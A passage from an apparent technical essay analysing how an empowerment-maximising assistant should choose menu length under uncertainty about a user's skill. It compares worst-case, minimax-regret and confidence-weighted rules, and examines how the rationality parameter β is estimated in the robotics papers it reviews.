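However, rectangular sets can describe a person badly. For example, two people might each move a cursor with two joysticks, one for each hand. One person has a steady left hand and a right hand so shaky that the cursor goes either way at random. The other has a steady right hand and an equally shaky left hand. In a ten-step task that alternates between the joysticks, each person always gets five steps right and gets each of the other five right half the time, so their chance of completing the task without error is one in 32. A rectangular set allows the shaky hand to change from step to step. In the worst case, the hand in use is always the shaky one, and the estimated chance falls to one in 1,024, even though each person has one steady hand.

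*Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) examines the connection between two versions of the problem. In the static version, one unknown model holds for the whole task, while in the game version, an opponent picks the worst probabilities as the task goes on. The static version better fits a person with a lasting disability or a stable level of skill. The distinction matters less if the same model is worst at every step, as with the novice and the skilled user.

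### How the choice of set determines the caution

On any menu with more than one option, a person with a higher β has more power. The worst-case estimate therefore comes from the lowest β in the set, and the assistant plans for that user alone. If the set contains the novice (β = 2) and the skilled user (β = 4), the assistant shows about 6 options. Adding a hundred expert users to the set would not change that number.

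If the set includes a less reliable user with β = 1, the menu shrinks to 2 options. If it includes anyone with β below about 0.88, the menu shrinks to a single item, because that person would choose correctly between two options less than 71% of the time, which the power formula (with ζ = 2) scores below having no choice. The skilled user then loses all 3.80 bits, even if the less reliable user never opens the program.

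Designers can base the set on data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes a method that uses past observations to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, then finds the plan with the best worst case over that region. The designer still has to choose the probability. Suppose the assistant estimates a user's β at 3, with a standard error of 0.5. The menu that suits β = 3 has 19 options. If the assistant plans for the lower end of a 50% confidence interval, it shows the same user 13 options. With a 95% interval it shows 7, with a 99% interval 5, and with a 99.9% interval 3. Researchers often use 95% by convention, but the convention is unrelated to how many options a person can handle.

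The worst-case rule leads to fewer options in the menu example because the models there differ only in skill, so one of them is worst on every menu. The rule can preserve options when the possible users need different ones, as with the two joystick users. Each has one steady hand and knows which it is. Suppose the assistant can connect the left stick, the right stick or both. If it connects only one, the person whose hand on that side is shaky has 0 bits. If it connects both, each person has 1 bit. The worst-case rule therefore keeps both sticks, whereas an assistant confident about one model could disconnect the stick that the other person needs.

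Pessimism about a person's goals also discourages an assistant from restricting their options. Suppose the assistant measures the person's power as their average chance of attaining a goal, and takes the worst case over which goals the person is likely to have. Any menu that leaves out an option then scores zero, because the person might want exactly that option, so the assistant would show everything. A designer who asks for "pessimistic assumptions" about human power therefore has to say whether they mean pessimism about ability, which shortens the menu, or about goals, which lengthens it.

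### What the person knows about their own ability

The assistant has to act without knowing which model of the person is true, but the person may know. This affects the order in which the minimum and the maximum apply. Someone who knows which of their hands is steady uses that hand and has 1 bit of empowerment under either model. Their worst-case empowerment is the minimum over models of the maximum over inputs, which is 1 bit.

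Someone who does not know, perhaps because both joysticks are new to them, needs one way of using the sticks that serves under both models. The best they can do is use each hand half the time. Half of their movements then carry information and half are noise, so they have 0.5 bits under either model. This figure is the maximum over inputs of the minimum over models. It can never exceed the other one:

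max over inputs of [ min over models ] ≤ min over models of [ max over inputs ].

This is because an informed person could use whatever inputs the uninformed person chooses, or find better ones for the model that holds.

Information theorists study the uninformed case as the compound channel, in which a sender knows the set of possible channels but not which one is in use. *Feedback Does Not Increase the Capacity of Compound Channels with Additive Noise* (2016) defines the capacity of this channel as the highest rate at which a sender whose signals do not depend on the channel in use can make errors arbitrarily rare across the whole set. *A General Formula for Compound Channel Capacity* (2016) explains that results for a single known channel do not carry over because their codes are built for that channel, while a compound channel needs one code that works for every channel in the set. *Equivalence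 for Networks with Adversarial State* (2014) gives the capacity both when the sender does not know the channel and when the sender does, and notes that the minimum and maximum swap order in the second case.

It also proves that a channel inside a larger network is equivalent to one with the higher capacity if the rest of the network can carry any feedback from the receiver to the sender, and to one with the lower capacity if it can't. A person with two joysticks gets feedback by watching the cursor, and a few trial movements would show them which hand to trust. Learning this kind of thing doesn't always help. With two buttons that sometimes do each other's job, pressing each button half the time is best whatever the error rate, so knowing the error rate doesn't increase a person's empowerment. An assistant will underrate people who know their own strengths if it always uses the lower capacity,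 and overrate beginners if it always uses the higher one.

Nilim and El Ghaoui prove that "perfect duality" holds in their decision processes, so the order makes no difference there. Whether a designer can ignore the order depends on which people the set contains. Suppose each person has one steady hand and one shaky hand, and has to make a single cursor movement. People who know which hand is steady always succeed. People who don't know can pick a hand at random and succeed three quarters of the time. If the designer makes the set rectangular by letting each hand be steady or shaky independently, the set also includes a person with two shaky hands, who succeeds half the time whatever they know. The two orders now agree, but only because the least favourable person in both is someone the designer had originally ruled out.

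The difference between the two figures also shows how much a person could gain from information. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the robot can do either of two tasks, and the person has two buttons. If the robot commits in advance to what each button does, a reliable user can get whichever task they want and has 1 bit. If it plans to respond to the buttons but does not say how, the modelled person expects the worst from both, presses one at random and has −1 bit (with ζ = 2). Doing one fixed task without asking gives 0 bits, so the robot does best to label the buttons.

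### The case for pessimism

An assistant that compares many actions tends to choose one that gives the person less control than it estimated. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose an assistant compares three interfaces that give a person equal control, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 bit. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 bits too high on average. This average error rises to 1.5 bits with ten interfaces and 2.5 bits with a hundred.

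Errors in β can have this effect because Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary with the situation. This gives the robot a reason to prefer situations in which people choose well, but it will also prefer situations in which it wrongly believes that they do. If a user's true β is 3 on each of four screen designs, and the assistant's estimate for each has a standard error of 0.5, the highest estimate will typically be about 3.5. The assistant therefore chooses that design and shows 33 options, expecting the user to have 3.1 bits when they have 2.3. The right menu of 19 options would have given them 2.4, so only about 0.1 bits of the 0.8-bit shortfall is harm to the user, and the rest is the assistant's overestimate. The harm is greater if the user's true β differs between designs, because the assistant may then pass over the one on which they choose best.

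The "wishful thinking" that Heitzig and Potham warn of would be more serious than random error, because it would always make people look more capable than they are. A worst-case rule offers some protection, because an inflated model has no effect as long as the set includes one that rates people's abilities lower. However, the designer has to choose the set before training and prevent training from changing it. If the robot can discard models that seem not to fit, it may discard the ones that rate people lower.

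The power formula gives another reason for caution. A menu with one item scores 0 bits, so the novice can lose at most 1.09 bits to over-restriction. The loss from option clutter has no such limit, and a menu of 1,000 options would leave the novice with −4.2 bits. Clutter does even more damage if some wrong choices destroy work or cost money, which the formula doesn't include.

None of this shows that planning for the worst case is the right correction. An assistant can subtract the average overestimate in Smith and Winkler's analysis without planning for its least capable user. The blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method treats the options as members of a group and pulls each estimate towards the group's average, pulling less reliable estimates more strongly. Unlike the worst-case rule, it requires an assumption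 about how the true values vary.

Heitzig and Potham's partial remedy is soft maximisation, in which the robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β_r × Q), where Q is the long-term human power, in bits, that it expects from the action. The parameter β_r sets how strongly the robot favours actions with higher Q. A low β_r gives more protection against actions whose Q is overestimated, but it also makes the robot take more actions that it estimates to be disempowering. Their gridworld experiment used β_r = 5.

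That value gives the novice little protection in the menu example. If the assistant mistakes the novice for the skilled user, it is about 160 times as likely to show 54 options as 6, and every length from 26 to 113 options is at least half as likely as 54. With β_r = 1, a menu of 54 is still nearly three times as likely as a menu of 6, and the assistant now often chooses badly even when its model is correct. Soft maximisation helps more when an action's apparent advantage is small, because the robot then spreads its choices over the alternatives instead of always taking the one with the inflated score.

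### Worst case and regret on the menu

When the assistant cannot tell the novice from the skilled user, the worst-case rule gives both the novice's menu. The novice loses nothing, but the skilled user loses 1.39 bits at the exact optimum of 6.4 options, or 1.47 bits when the assistant rounds down to 6.

The rule also gives the assistant no reason to find out who is using the program. If the assistant doesn't know, the best worst-case estimate is the novice's 1.09 bits. If a short test identified the user before the assistant chose a menu, the skilled user would get 3.80 bits and the novice would still get 1.09, so the lowest figure would not change. An assistant that looks only at the lowest figure would skip the test if it had even a small drawback, although the test would give the skilled user about 1.5 more bits.

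Minimax regret is another rule that needs no weights. For each menu, the assistant calculates how much each user would lose compared with their own best menu. It then chooses the menu whose larger loss is smallest. The skilled user loses more on short menus, and the novice loses more on long ones. With ζ = 2, both users lose 0.39 bits at 18.5 options, and neither loses more than 0.41 bits on a menu of 18 or 19. *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2015) observes that most research on robust decision processes has concentrated on the worst-case rule.

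Averaging the two users' power in bits, with equal weights, produced the same menu length, but minimax regret does not give a shorter menu if most users are novices.

One weakness of minimax regret is that it depends on which menus the program could have shown. If the screen holds at most 20 options, the skilled user's loss is measured against a menu of 20 instead of 54, and the rule chooses 15 options, even though 18 or 19 would still fit. The rule is also sensitive to both ends of the set. If an expert whose β is 6, and whose best menu has about 400 options, replaces the skilled user, the rule chooses 51 options. The novice then has −0.24 bits and would be better off with no choice. The worst-case rule would stay at 6 options in both cases.

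How much either user loses follows from the power formula. Let k* be the best menu length for a person, so that e^β − 1 = (ζ − 1)k*. If the assistant shows r times that many options, the chance of a correct choice is e^β / [k*(r + ζ − 1)], compared with e^β / (ζk*) at the best length. Subtracting the two power values gives

loss in bits = −log2[ r × (ζ / (r + ζ − 1))^ζ ].

The loss does not depend on the rationality parameter β, so a novice and an expert lose the same number of bits when the menu is three times too long. When ζ = 2, the loss is log2[(1 + r)² / 4r], which is the same for r and 1/r. The table gives the loss for ζ = 2 and two other values of ζ.

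| Menu length compared with the best | ζ = 1.5 | ζ = 2 | ζ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight times as long | 0.75 | 1.34 | 2.21 |
| Twice as long | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Half as long | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| One eighth as long | 1.11 | 1.34 | 1.51 |

*Bits lost, calculated from Heitzig and Potham's formula.*

An assistant that confuses the novice with the skilled user makes roughly an eightfold error. With ζ = 3, the loss is 2.2 bits for eight times too many options and 1.5 bits for eight times too few, so a designer has some reason to err towards a low estimate of ability. With ζ = 1.5, the losses are 0.75 bits for too many and 1.1 bits for too few. A designer who chose ζ = 1.5 and planned for the least capable user, believing this to be the safe error, would be making the error that loses more bits.

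Even with ζ = 3, the argument for the worst case is weaker than the table suggests. Raising ζ from 2 to 3 already halves every user's best menu, to about 3 options for the novice and 27 for the skilled user. The worst-case rule would then give the skilled user 3 options, a loss of about 1.6 bits. Minimax regret accounts for the larger clutter penalty and gives about 9 options, so neither user loses much more than half a bit.

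## Weighting the estimate by confidence in the model

A designer may find the worst-case rule too cautious and a plain average not cautious enough. A confidence-weighted estimate usually lies between the two. It stays near the average while the assistant has good reason to trust its model of the person's abilities, and falls as that trust weakens. The assistant can base that trust on agreement among several capability models or on one model's record of predicting what the person does. Roboticists have mostly used the prediction record, which they track with the rationality parameter β.

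### Lowering the estimate when models disagree

In the simplest method, the assistant penalizes spread in its power estimates by subtracting c times their standard deviation from their mean. The designer chooses c. If the novice (β = 2) and the skilled user (β = 4) are equally likely, the standard deviation is half the difference between their estimates, so setting c = 1 gives the lower estimate. The assistant then shows 6 options, as it does under the worst-case rule. With c = 0.5, it shows about 10.

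If c is larger than 1, the assistant can choose a menu that is worse for everyone. With c = 2 it shows 4 options, which gives the novice 1.02 bits and the skilled user 1.85. Both would have more power with 6 options (1.09 and 2.33 bits), but the shorter menu scores higher because it brings the two estimates closer together. The value of c above which this can happen falls as the ensemble grows, and is one third for ten equally weighted models.

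An exponential average doesn't have this flaw:

confidence-weighted power = −(1/ρ) log2 E[2^(−ρ × power)],

where E is the weighted average over the models and ρ (rho) is a positive number that sets the degree of caution. Raising any user's power always raises this score. When ρ is close to 0, the score is close to the plain average, and for small ρ it is roughly the mean minus 0.35ρ times the variance. As ρ grows, the score approaches the worst-case estimate.

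Heitzig and Potham apply this kind of average only to uncertain futures, and here it is extended to capability models. Their version lacks the factor 1/ρ, which does not affect the ranking of actions. Two of their conditions still seem reasonable for uncertain models: the score should rise whenever power rises, and delaying all of a person's goals equally should not change which action ranks higher. Such a delay subtracts the same number of bits under every model.

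| Rule | Best menu | Novice's power | Skilled user's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of bits (ρ near 0) | 18.5 options | 0.69 bits | 3.43 bits |
| Exponential average, ρ = 0.5 | 12.0 options | 0.95 bits | 3.06 bits |
| Exponential average, ρ = 1 | 9.6 options | 1.02 bits | 2.88 bits |
| Exponential average, ρ = 2 | 7.7 options | 1.08 bits | 2.65 bits |
| Exponential average, ρ very large | 6.4 options | 1.09 bits | 2.33 bits |

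*Arithmetic from Heitzig and Potham's menu formula with ζ = 2 and equal weights. Power is for the menu rounded to a whole number of options.*

The menu shortens mostly at low values of ρ. Raising ρ from 0 to 1 nearly halves it, and the skilled user loses 0.55 bits while the novice gains 0.33. A designer may also choose ρ = 1 for convenience, because it is the only value at which Heitzig and Potham's long-term objective can be computed one step at a time. If the designer used the same ρ for both purposes, that choice would also fix how cautious the assistant is about the person's skill.

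Unlike the worst-case rule, the exponential average depends on how common each kind of user is. With ρ = 1, the assistant shows about 7 options if nine in ten users are novices and 21 if nine in ten are skilled. The exponential average also gives the assistant a reason to find out who is using the program. With equal weights and ρ = 1, a test that identified the user before the assistant chose a menu would raise this average by about 0.2 bits. The same test would raise the plain average by 0.4 bits and leave the worst-case estimate unchanged.

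However, a positive ρ protects against only one of the two errors. When users differ only in skill, their estimates move further apart as the menu grows, so a higher ρ always shortens the menu. Heitzig and Potham's derivation also allows negative values of ρ, but they reject these because they want the robot to reduce uncertainty. With ρ = −1, the exponential average ranks menus by the average effective number of goals, which earlier gave a menu of about 49 options. The designer's choice of ρ therefore determines where the menu falls between cluttered and restrictive.

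### β as the robot's confidence in its model

The other kind of confidence weighting changes what β means. In most work on learning from people, including *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), β describes how rational the person is. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) instead treats β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains what the person is doing, and calls it model confidence.

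In their example, a small quadcopter flies through a room where someone is walking. The robot assumes that the person is heading for a known place by the most direct route, and uses the Boltzmann rule to turn this assumption into a probability for each possible step. It keeps a belief over roughly ten values of β, from very low to very high. After each observed step, it multiplies the belief in each β by the probability that β gave to the step, then rescales the beliefs to sum to 1.

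One surprising step can change these beliefs a great deal. For a person 3 metres from the goal, Fisac and colleagues' formula makes a 1-metre step straight towards it about 110,000 times as likely as a 1-metre step sideways when β = 10, but only 1.06 times as likely when β = 0.05. Seeing the person step sideways therefore nearly rules out the high value. Between observations, the robot also moves its beliefs back towards equal probabilities, so that older steps count for less and confidence can recover.

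A lower β widens the predictions, because a person who might step in any direction could soon be almost anywhere nearby. The robot calculates where the person might be at each future moment by averaging over its beliefs about β. Allowing for the quadcopter's drift from its planned path, the planner rejects any point where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%. Wider predictions rule out more points, so the robot keeps a greater distance from the person.

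Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared the inferred β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three methods performed about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's model, the robot almost always kept a safe distance with the inferred β but came closer with either fixed value. It also reached its own goal sooner with the inferred β. When people headed for a goal missing from the model, the robot kept similar distances with all three methods but reached its own goal several seconds sooner with the inferred β.

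This is fair evidence that the method adapts to surprises, though the comparison left out a moderate fixed β, which might have done better than either extreme. The people in the recordings also could not react to the quadcopter.

Later researchers applied the idea to faster traffic. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes a simulated car crossing an intersection at 21 metres per second when another driver pulls out too early. The prediction software expected that driver to wait because the surrounding cars had stopped. The car detected a possible collision 47.8 metres before the stop line when it used model confidence, but without it detected the danger at 5.83 metres and crashed despite braking at full force. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) uses the same kind of belief but reverses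 the scale. An infinite β there means ignoring the model, so a designer who copied β from one system to another could get its meaning backwards.

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent successor that keeps a joint probability distribution over β and the person's goal. It represents the person's possible future positions as thousands of sampled points, which a graphics processor updates in parallel. The system can make about 125 predictions a second for one person, roughly 300 times as many as a simple version running on an ordinary processor. In a test with five people walking around a room, it made 11 a second.

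In those tests, when several people were in the room, the wider predictions covered most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues dealt with this by excluding fast movements from the predictions for anyone standing still. Near-misses still occurred, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and the people. They also noticed that people often changed course in response to the robot, which the model does not represent.

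### When the assistant's ignorance looks like the person's inability

In motion prediction, the robot should stay clear of a person it can't predict, whether β falls because the person is erratic or because the model is poor. This mostly just slows the robot down. But in a power estimate, a low β means that the person would often fail to attain their goals, so the assistant offers them less.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) shows how different β can be from skill. A robot arm learns from demonstrations how a person wants it to carry a cup. It can represent three concerns: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and staying away from a laptop. The robot keeps a joint belief over β and the weights on these concerns.

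In one example, a computer generated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table. The robot identified the right concern and assigned the highest β. When a real person demonstrated the same thing less steadily, the robot identified the same concern with a moderately high β. The computer then generated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, which the robot had no way to represent. The robot's belief spread over all the possible weights and settled on the lowest values of β, so this perfect demonstration received a lower β than the person's unsteady one.

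That result suits Bobu and colleagues' purpose. If β is near 0, the robot learns almost nothing about the person's aims from the demonstration, so it keeps its earlier beliefs. But a flawless demonstrator would appear almost powerless if an assistant used this β to estimate how many goals that person could attain.

A smaller version of the same mistake can occur with the menu. Suppose the skilled user works with 6 options, and the assistant guesses from the context which one they want. In a third of tasks, the user has a purpose that the assistant's model lacks, so the guess is wrong. The user still picks the option they want 92% of the time, but their choice matches the assistant's guess only 62% of the time. That is close to the 60% expected of a novice if the assistant always guessed right. The assistant therefore infers a β of about 2.1, for which the best menu has 7 options instead of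 54. The user may need an option the assistant has not thought of, but the low β is a reason to keep the menu short.

Heitzig and Potham require the set of possible goals to be broad enough to cover every state of the world, but this does not prevent the mistake. Their robot needs no belief about the person's current goal because it takes the model of human behaviour, including β, as given. An assistant that estimates β from behaviour must assume something about the person's goals to count a choice as correct or wrong.

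The assistant can also overestimate the user's skill. If it expects the user to want the first item, and the user clicks that item out of habit, the match looks like skill. The assistant then infers a high β and adds options that the user cannot handle.

β also has no meaning until the designer fixes the scale of the model's values because, as Bobu and colleagues point out, doubling every value and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged. The quadcopter's values are distances walked, while a menu option is worth either 1 or 0. A β of 2 from the quadcopter therefore can't be used to judge whether someone is a novice at using menus.

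### Separate parameters for fit and skill

The obvious fix is to use two parameters, one for how often the assistant's model captures what the person is trying to do and one for how reliably the person gets what they want. Bobu and colleagues take a step towards this with a method for learning from physical corrections, in which a person pushes the robot's arm as it moves. The robot estimates β from how efficient the push was for the change it produced, then uses this estimate to judge whether its model can explain the correction. To learn how β relates to whether the model can explain a push, the researchers told people what to aim for and labelled each push as explained or unexplained. In their examples, a robot with a fixed β learned false preferences from unexplained pushes and moved erratically, while the new method largely ignored those pushes.

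The method has no separate parameter for skill, though, so someone with a tremor who pushes partly sideways also receives a low β, even if the robot's model represents their aim correctly. The robot would then tend to disregard the correction, because the method treats the person's difficulty with the movement as a gap in the model.

One set of observations may not be enough to estimate even two parameters. On the 6-option menu, a user with β = 2.1 whose aims the assistant always guesses correctly produces a 62% match. So does a user with β = 4 whose aims it misreads a third of the time. On a menu of 54 options, the matches would be 13% and 34%, so observing the user on menus of different lengths could distinguish the two explanations.

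A more direct way to estimate β is to give the person a few tasks with a known aim, such as finding a named option, so that the assistant doesn't have to guess the aim. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, did this with simulated and real people pursuing goals that the researchers had set. The estimate may not carry over to other tasks. The fitted β hardly varied between goals for simulated people who were too short-sighted, but it varied a good deal more for those who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen.

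Misfit may also be hard to notice. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot can sometimes explain an unfamiliar aim fairly well using the concerns in its model, and then mistake the remaining difference for slight noise. This is more likely when the model is more flexible. More observations help, because a wrong explanation that fits one demonstration will eventually fail to fit others.

Once the assistant has both parameters, it should use the fit parameter to decide how much a person's behaviour reveals about their skill. A poor fit should not lower its estimate of the person's chance of attaining each goal. Suppose the assistant first considers the novice and the skilled user equally likely, then finds that its model explains almost none of the person's behaviour. With a single β, the estimate of β falls towards 0 and the menu shrinks to one item. With two parameters, the behaviour provides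 little evidence about skill, so both users remain about equally likely. The assistant then shows about 18 options if it averages the power estimates in bits.

With the repair, the assistant is therefore uncertain about the person's skill instead of mistakenly believing that the person is unskilled. How much this helps depends on what the assistant does with the uncertainty. If it also uses an exponential average, the menu falls to about 10 options with ρ = 1 and to 6 with a very large ρ. The person again receives fewer options because the assistant doesn't understand the person, although the restriction is milder than a menu of one. Bobu and colleagues suggest that robots working with people could instead stop and ask whenever every explanation has a low β. Similarly, the assistant could ask what is missing before it removes anything from the menu.

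### Why the safer error in learning is not safer for menus

Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't estimate β accurately to err on the low side. Their robot learns a reward function, which describes what the person wants, from demonstrations, comparisons between two courses of action, and the moments when the person stops the robot. In simulated grid worlds, overestimating β made the results much worse, while underestimating it did less harm.

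They explain that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is among those that best fit the person's choices, whatever β the robot assumes. A higher assumed β makes the robot more confident in whatever it infers. But if the person does make a mistake, the probability that the robot's model gives to that choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

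Suppose a robot is deciding between two reward functions that rank a pair of options in opposite orders, with a difference in value of 1. Each choice the person makes multiplies the odds by e^β. One choice makes the robot 98% sure of its conclusion if the assumed β is 4, even if the choice was a slip, but only 73% sure if the assumed β is 1. For a reliable person, the low value only delays learning, since four correct choices at β = 1 count as much as one at β = 4. The robot fails to learn only if the assumed β is 0.

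Ghosal and colleagues also tested fitted values of β against a default of 1 with seven people. The fitted values gave better results for demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls, and were no worse for comparisons. Because the study was small and tested fitted values against a default, the advice to err low rests mainly on the simulations and proofs.

The advice does not apply to choosing how many options to offer. In reward learning, β determines how much the robot should infer from a choice, whereas in the menu formula it determines how much the person gains from having the choice. A robot that underestimates β while learning stays uncertain for longer about what the person wants, but observing further choices can make up for this. An assistant that underestimates β when it builds a menu removes options the person could have used, and the person loses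 power every time they use that menu. Neither direction of error is safer in general, since the loss formula is symmetric when ζ = 2.

Ghosal and colleagues' own results show a limit to the advice within reward learning. When a robot chooses which kind of feedback to request, β affects that choice as well as how the robot interprets the answer. In one of their tests, simulated people were very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1), but the robot assumed β = 1 for both. It therefore undervalued the comparisons, and the results improved greatly when it used the correct β to choose its questions. Ghosal and colleagues also found that comparisons are more informative for people with a low β and demonstrations for people with a high one. A comparison offers two options and a demonstration in effect offers every possible course of action, so here too the robot needs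 an accurate β to choose how many options to offer.

An assistant that both learns from a person and chooses their menu can interpret the person's choices with a β somewhat below its best estimate, and build the menu with the best estimate itself. If it used β = 2 for both purposes with a person whose true β is 4, it would still learn what they want, after about twice as many choices, but it would keep showing them the novice's menu.

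## Updating estimates of skill and error from what a person does

Averaging, planning for the worst case and weighting by confidence help an assistant choose a menu while it is unsure who is using it, but they don't reduce that uncertainty. To learn which capability model fits, the assistant has to watch what the person does. Updating can correct an estimate of ability that is too high or too low, so it could in principle prevent both option clutter and over-restriction. However, the assistant first has to recognise the person's mistakes, which usually requires knowing what they wanted.

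### One update on the menu

Suppose the assistant considers the novice (β = 2) and the skilled user (β = 4) equally likely, averages their power in bits and shows 18 options. The skilled user would find the option they want 76.3% of the time and the novice 30.3% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the user is skilled by the ratio of the probabilities that the two models gave to what happened:

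correct choice: 0.763 / 0.303 ≈ 2.5

wrong choice: 0.237 / 0.697 ≈ 0.34

The table shows a user who makes two correct choices, then a wrong one, then another correct one. The menu stays at 18 options, and the last column gives the menu length that would suit the assistant's updated beliefs.

| Latest choice | Odds that the user is skilled | Probability | Best menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.0 | 50% | 18 options |
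| Correct | 2.5 | 72% | 31 options |
| Correct | 6.3 | 86% | 42 options |
| Wrong | 2.2 | 68% | 29 options |
| Correct | 5.4 | 84% | 41 options |

*Arithmetic from Heitzig and Potham's formula with ζ = 2, averaging power in bits.*

The first few choices have a large effect. If the first one had been wrong, the best menu would have fallen to about 10 options. After ten choices, the odds in favour of the right model typically reach about 90 to 1 for a skilled user and about 110 to 1 for a novice. The best menu then has about 53 options for the skilled user and about 6 for the novice, close to what each should have. On a shorter menu, where both users usually succeed, each choice reveals less about which model is right.

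This works because one of the two models is true. A user with β = 3 would pick correctly 54% of the time, which is almost the rate at which the evidence for the two models balances. The odds then wander at random instead of settling in the middle. After 25 choices, there is about a 40% chance that the assistant assigns more than 99% probability to one of the models, although both are wrong. It would then move this user from a menu of 18 options, which was nearly ideal, to one of about 6 or about 54. Adding more values of β to the set easily fixes this problem.

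### The need to know the goal

In the example, the assistant knew whether each choice was correct. In practice, it sees only that the user clicked "Export", for example, and has to judge whether they meant to.

If the assistant has no idea what the user wants, it can't learn anything about their skill from the click. Suppose the user is equally likely to want any of the 18 options, independently each time. The skilled user clicks "Export" mostly when they want it, and the novice often clicks it by mistake, but overall each clicks it one time in 18. Every click has the same probability under both models, so the odds are still 1:1 after a thousand clicks.

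An assistant that always knew which option the user wanted could carry it out without showing a menu. To update its estimate of the user's skill from ordinary use, an assistant has to infer the user's goals, which researchers turned to empowerment partly to avoid doing.

A partial guess helps somewhat. Suppose the assistant gives one option a 50% chance of being the one the user wants and spreads the rest evenly over the other 17. If the user clicks the expected option, the odds that they are skilled are multiplied by 2.3, almost as much as before. If they click something else, the odds are multiplied by 0.74 instead of 0.34, because the assistant's guess may have been wrong. This makes the assistant less likely to mistake skilled users with unusual aims for novices, but it also makes learning more than three times slower. The assistant also has to know how good its guesses are, or it will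 again mistake its wrong guesses for the user's errors.

### Calibration tasks with known targets

When a task has a known aim, as in those Ghosal and colleagues set, the assistant does not have to guess it. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera (2024), in *Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains*, point out that it is easy to estimate someone's precision when the target is known, by measuring how far each attempt lands from it and taking the standard deviation of the errors. They describe an earlier method for darts players that required them to aim every throw at the centre of the board, which made it unusable in most ordinary games.

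If each task is to find a named option on the menu, the Boltzmann rule gives the standard error of the estimated β after n tasks as

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)),

where p is the chance of a correct choice. With 18 options and a user whose β is 3, 16 tasks give a standard error of about 0.5. An error of that size makes the menu about 1.65 times too long or too short, which costs the user only 0.09 bits. A brief test would therefore be enough if the user performed equally well in the test and in real work. But someone who can find "Export" when told to look for it may still not know that exporting is what their task requires.

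Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, ran calibration tasks with a sip-and-puff device, which people with severe motor impairments can operate by breathing through a straw. The device distinguishes four signals (hard sip, soft sip, hard puff and soft puff), which move a robot along one dimension at a time or switch between dimensions. In one task, the screen showed a robot action and the person chose the signal for it, which tested how well they remembered the controls. In another, the screen showed the name of a signal and the person tried to produce that signal, which measured how often the device registered a different one.

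The assistant combines the two results to work out which action the person intended:

P(action | signal) ∝ P(action) × Σ P(signal | intended signal) × P(intended signal | action),

where the sum runs over the four signals the person might have intended. It steps in only when the most likely action calls for a different signal from the one it received and its uncertainty is below a set limit. A filtering version then blocks the signal, while a corrective version replaces it with the one it believes the person intended.

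Ten people tested both versions in a simulated navigation task, with 120 trials for each version and 120 without assistance. The corrective version shortened the trials, raised the success rate and reduced the reported workload. Without assistance, people who succeeded sometimes needed three times the minimum number of switches between dimensions. Both versions reduced switches to the minimum, but trials with filtering took longer than trials without assistance. Two switches in one direction had the same effect as one switch in the other, and people without assistance could use this longer route to recover quickly. The filter blocked the extra switches as mistakes, so people could no longer recover this way.

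This is good evidence that a personal noise model can help, although the experiment made the rest of the inference easier. People followed set paths to a displayed destination, so the assistant had a good idea of which action should come next. That expectation enters the formula as P(action) and can change which action the assistant infers. Suppose a person's soft puffs register as hard 20% of the time and their hard puffs register correctly 90% of the time. If both were equally likely beforehand, there is an 18% chance that a hard reading was meant as a soft puff. If the route made a soft puff nine times as likely as a hard one, the chance is 67%. The assistant can learn from calibration how noisy the person's signals are, but it still needs a guess about the goal to correct a particular signal.

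### Inferring goals and skill together

An assistant can also estimate both the goal and the skill from the same behaviour, but it then needs some assumption about how goals vary. Suppose it doesn't know which of 18 options a user wants, but assumes that the user wants the same one on two consecutive days. The skilled user clicks the same item both times 58% of the time, and the novice 12% of the time. Two matching clicks therefore multiply the odds that the user is skilled by 4.9, and two different clicks multiply them by 0.47. But if a skilled user's needs change from day to day, most of their clicks will differ, and the assistant will mistake them for a novice.

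Archibald and Nieves-Rivera assume that the person wants a high score. Their method uses data on where darts land, without knowing where the player aimed. A dart in a poor region may come from a good target and an unsteady hand, or from a steady hand and a bad target. They call the two abilities execution skill and decision-making skill, and model the second with the Boltzmann rule, so their rationality parameter corresponds to β. For each combination of the two skill levels, the program multiplies the chance that such a player would choose a given target by the chance that the dart would then land where it did, and adds up these products over all possible targets. The sum is the weight that the throw gives to that combination.

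The program has to estimate the two skills jointly because each throw depends on both. In a one-dimensional version of darts with simulated players who chose targets badly, the joint method's error in estimating execution skill fell almost to zero within 1,000 throws. A version that kept separate estimates of each skill did not reach that accuracy, and neither did methods that assumed players chose targets well.

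The joint method is less accurate when a player has a hidden motive. One simulated player aimed as far from the best target as it could while still expecting a set fraction of the best score. In both versions of the game with a two-dimensional board, the method ended with larger errors for this player than for the others, though it still did better than the other methods. The method assumes that every player is trying to score points, so it can attribute some of this player's unusual aims to poor control.

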